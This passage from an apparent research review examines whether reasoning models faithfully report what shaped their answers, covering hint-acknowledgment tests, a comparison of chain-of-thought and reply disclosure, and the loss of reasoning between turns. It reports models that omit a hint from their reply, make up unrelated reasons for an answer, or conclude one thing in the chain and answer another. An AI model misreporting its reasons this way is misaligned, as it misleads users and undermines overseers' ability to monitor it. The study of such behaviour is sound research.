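All these models are now old. Young tested 12 reasoning models with published weights, several released around the start of 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Five of the hints were added text, and these changed 10,276 answers to the suggested option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought depended on the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

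The table shows eight of the models. For the last two columns, Young used a cruder search for keywords such as "professor", run separately on the chain of thought and the final reply.

| Model | Chain depends on hint (judge) | Keyword in chain | Keyword in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
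| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The rise from 39% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 does not show progress, because Young used more explicit hints than Chen and colleagues, a different standard for acknowledgment, and possibly an updated version of the model. The standard alone can change the figure a lot. When Young accepted any response with a matching keyword and sent only the rest to a panel of judges, DeepSeek-R1's rate on the same responses was 94.8%. For the professor's opinion, the average over all models was 97.3% by this method and 53.9% according to Sonnet.

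Young also counted only answers that the hint had changed, so a model that always listed the hint as an influence would score 100%. Some models come close to doing that. Before Karvonen and colleagues trained it, Qwen3-8B listed the hint as an influence in nearly every case, whether or not it had affected the answer.

The differences between hints are probably more reliable than the overall rate of acknowledgment. Acknowledgment rates were 79.4% for a leaked answer key but only 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer. Chua and Evans likewise got their lowest rates when the pressure came from the conversation, through an inserted earlier answer or a doubtful user. They speculate that some influences are more acceptable to mention than others. The high rate for the leaked answer key doesn't fit that explanation well, since a leaked key isn't a respectable source, though Young's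 wording explicitly told the model to use the information. Whether a hint is helpful or harmful also seems to affect how often DeepSeek-R1 reports it. Young describes a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers in which the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Model size explained very little of the variation in scores. QwQ-32B scored 56.3% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0%, although both have 32 billion parameters. Young concludes that training matters more than size. That may be right, but the 12 models differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the study which part of their training is responsible. The study also included no ordinary models, so the best direct comparison of reasoning and ordinary models is still the one from January 2025.

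Outsiders can't repeat the test on the current Claude models. Anthropic gives users at most a summary of the chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original. If a summary leaves out a hint, a researcher can't tell whether Claude or the summariser omitted it.

Planted hints are also a special case, because a hint is a short, conspicuous sentence that is easy to mention. Karvonen and colleagues also searched for odd behaviour in reasoning models, using ordinary prompts. They found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even when the chain of thought was visible, and some of the chains were unfaithful. The tools that read activations didn't help there either.

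### What reaches the reply

On average across Young's 12 models, the chain of thought mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the reply about 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. But at least part of the gap could arise without suppression, because the models were asked for exactly one answer and not for their reasons, so they could reply with a letter and a sentence about the subject.

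After inserting a reason to leave Einstein out of a list, Hao and colleagues asked the models, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own. When the reason was hatred of humans, the disclosure rate ranged from 1.0% to 17.9%. When the reason was plausible, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientists, the rate was 14.2% for Qwen3-8B, 35.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 70.9% for Qwen3-235B.

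In the other replies, the models made up reasons that had nothing to do with the cause. One said that Einstein overshadowed other scientists who also deserved a mention, which is the kind of reason a person might give for an unusual list.

The models could apparently still read the inserted sentence when they answered. One disclosure described an angry instruction in the model's private reasoning, and Qwen3-235B could hardly have guessed the right plausible reason 71% of the time. So the models reconstructed an explanation even though the real one was a few lines earlier in the text. A model can consult its written reasoning to explain an answer, but it has to have learned to do so.

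Some of these rates may be too low, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the question after every insertion, even when the item stayed on the list. With the plausible reason, DeepSeek-R1 kept the item 44% of the time. If none of those replies counted as disclosure, its disclosure rate among the lists that did change would be about 63%. The correction barely changes the rate for Qwen3-8B, which nearly always dropped the item.

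The researchers, not the model, wrote the sentence about hating humans, and developers train the assistant never to say such things. A model that refuses to repeat it may be staying in character, a habit that probably comes from preference optimisation rather than reasoning training. Hao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's activations aligned with a sycophancy direction while it made up its explanations. That fits an attempt to please the user, but a polite answer to a slightly critical question might produce the same pattern.

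Thinking before replying doesn't seem to make models more candid about uncertainty either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models documents that conflicted with what they knew. On items where the model had little certainty, Claude expressed appropriate doubt 62% of the time with reasoning on and 64% with it off, and Gemini did so 51% and 52% of the time. In one response, Gemini concluded in its chain of thought that the document was wrong but followed the document in its answer.

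### After the chain of thought has gone

Many conversations continue after the reasoning has disappeared from the context. The developers' guides describe different practices:

- Anthropic keeps reasoning from earlier turns by default on Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models. On its older models, the software strips out past reasoning when the user sends a new message.
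- DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* says that the chain of thought from earlier turns stays out of the context unless the model called a tool.
- OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, in a version written for GPT-5.5, says that the model's reasoning tokens are discarded between turns. A newer guide from OpenAI describes a setting that carries earlier reasoning forward on models that support it. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, the setting works only with GPT-5.6 and later.

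The guides are for developers who build their own software, so the chat apps may handle this differently. Even a model that normally keeps its reasoning can lose it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1, so if it takes over a conversation from Fable 5.1, it answers without that reasoning. The same happens when another model takes over after a refusal.

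Removing the reasoning text also removes its activations, since a transformer recomputes them only when it receives the same text again. The model then loses both the written record of its reasoning steps and its privileged access to them.

Suppose a model works out 36+59 in its chain of thought as 36+60−1, replies "95", and then no longer has the chain in its context. Asked how it got the answer, it may well say that it carried the 1, because that is the usual explanation. If the chain had used carrying, the same reply would have been true, but only by luck. Like Haiku, the model is reconstructing its method, even though it did write that method down.

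There seems to be little research on the explanations models give at this point, but an experiment would be simple to run on models with published weights. Researchers could collect problems that a model solved by an unusual written method, then ask it for an explanation with the chain of thought in place and again with it deleted. A second model, given only the question and the answer, would provide a baseline. If the first model did no better than the second once the chain was gone, its explanations would be pure reconstruction. Any advantage could come from information about its own habits, so the test would work best if the researchers assigned the methods at random.

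### Written and unwritten computation

Reasoning training has narrowed the gap for computation that the model writes down. It puts more of the process into text that later steps can use, and in the one direct comparison, reasoning models acknowledged the cues that swayed them far more often than ordinary models did. The improvement is partial because rewarding correct answers doesn't encourage a model to mention an influence when doing so doesn't help it answer correctly, and the reply omits much of what the chain of thought contains.

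The hint tests can't show whether reasoning models have also become better at describing what happens inside a forward pass. A hint is part of the prompt, so a model can read it and cite it without information about its own activations. The test with Greek letters and colours is more relevant, because gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, learned to do a hidden subtraction in a single pass and then generally gave incorrect reasons for its answers. But that study didn't compare the model with a version that had no reasoning training. Neither it nor the hint tests provide evidence that the gap has narrowed for unwritten computation.

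Reasoning training could even widen the gap in two ways. First, it can move computation out of the written reasoning. Chua and Evans point to earlier work in which models learned long multiplication with the written steps removed, and they expect a strong length penalty to encourage the same shortcut on other tasks. Second, a detailed chain of thought can make a number seem more credible without explaining it, as happened with Haiku's cosine.

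Researchers could measure the effect with the published Olmo checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. They could have each checkpoint answer 36+59 in one word, then ask it how it got the answer. They would have to trace the circuit in both, since the training might change how the model adds as well as how it describes adding. They would also need to ask for the explanation both with and without a new chain of thought. Extra reasoning at that stage could make the account longer and more plausible while drawing only on the question, the answer and what people usually say about addition.
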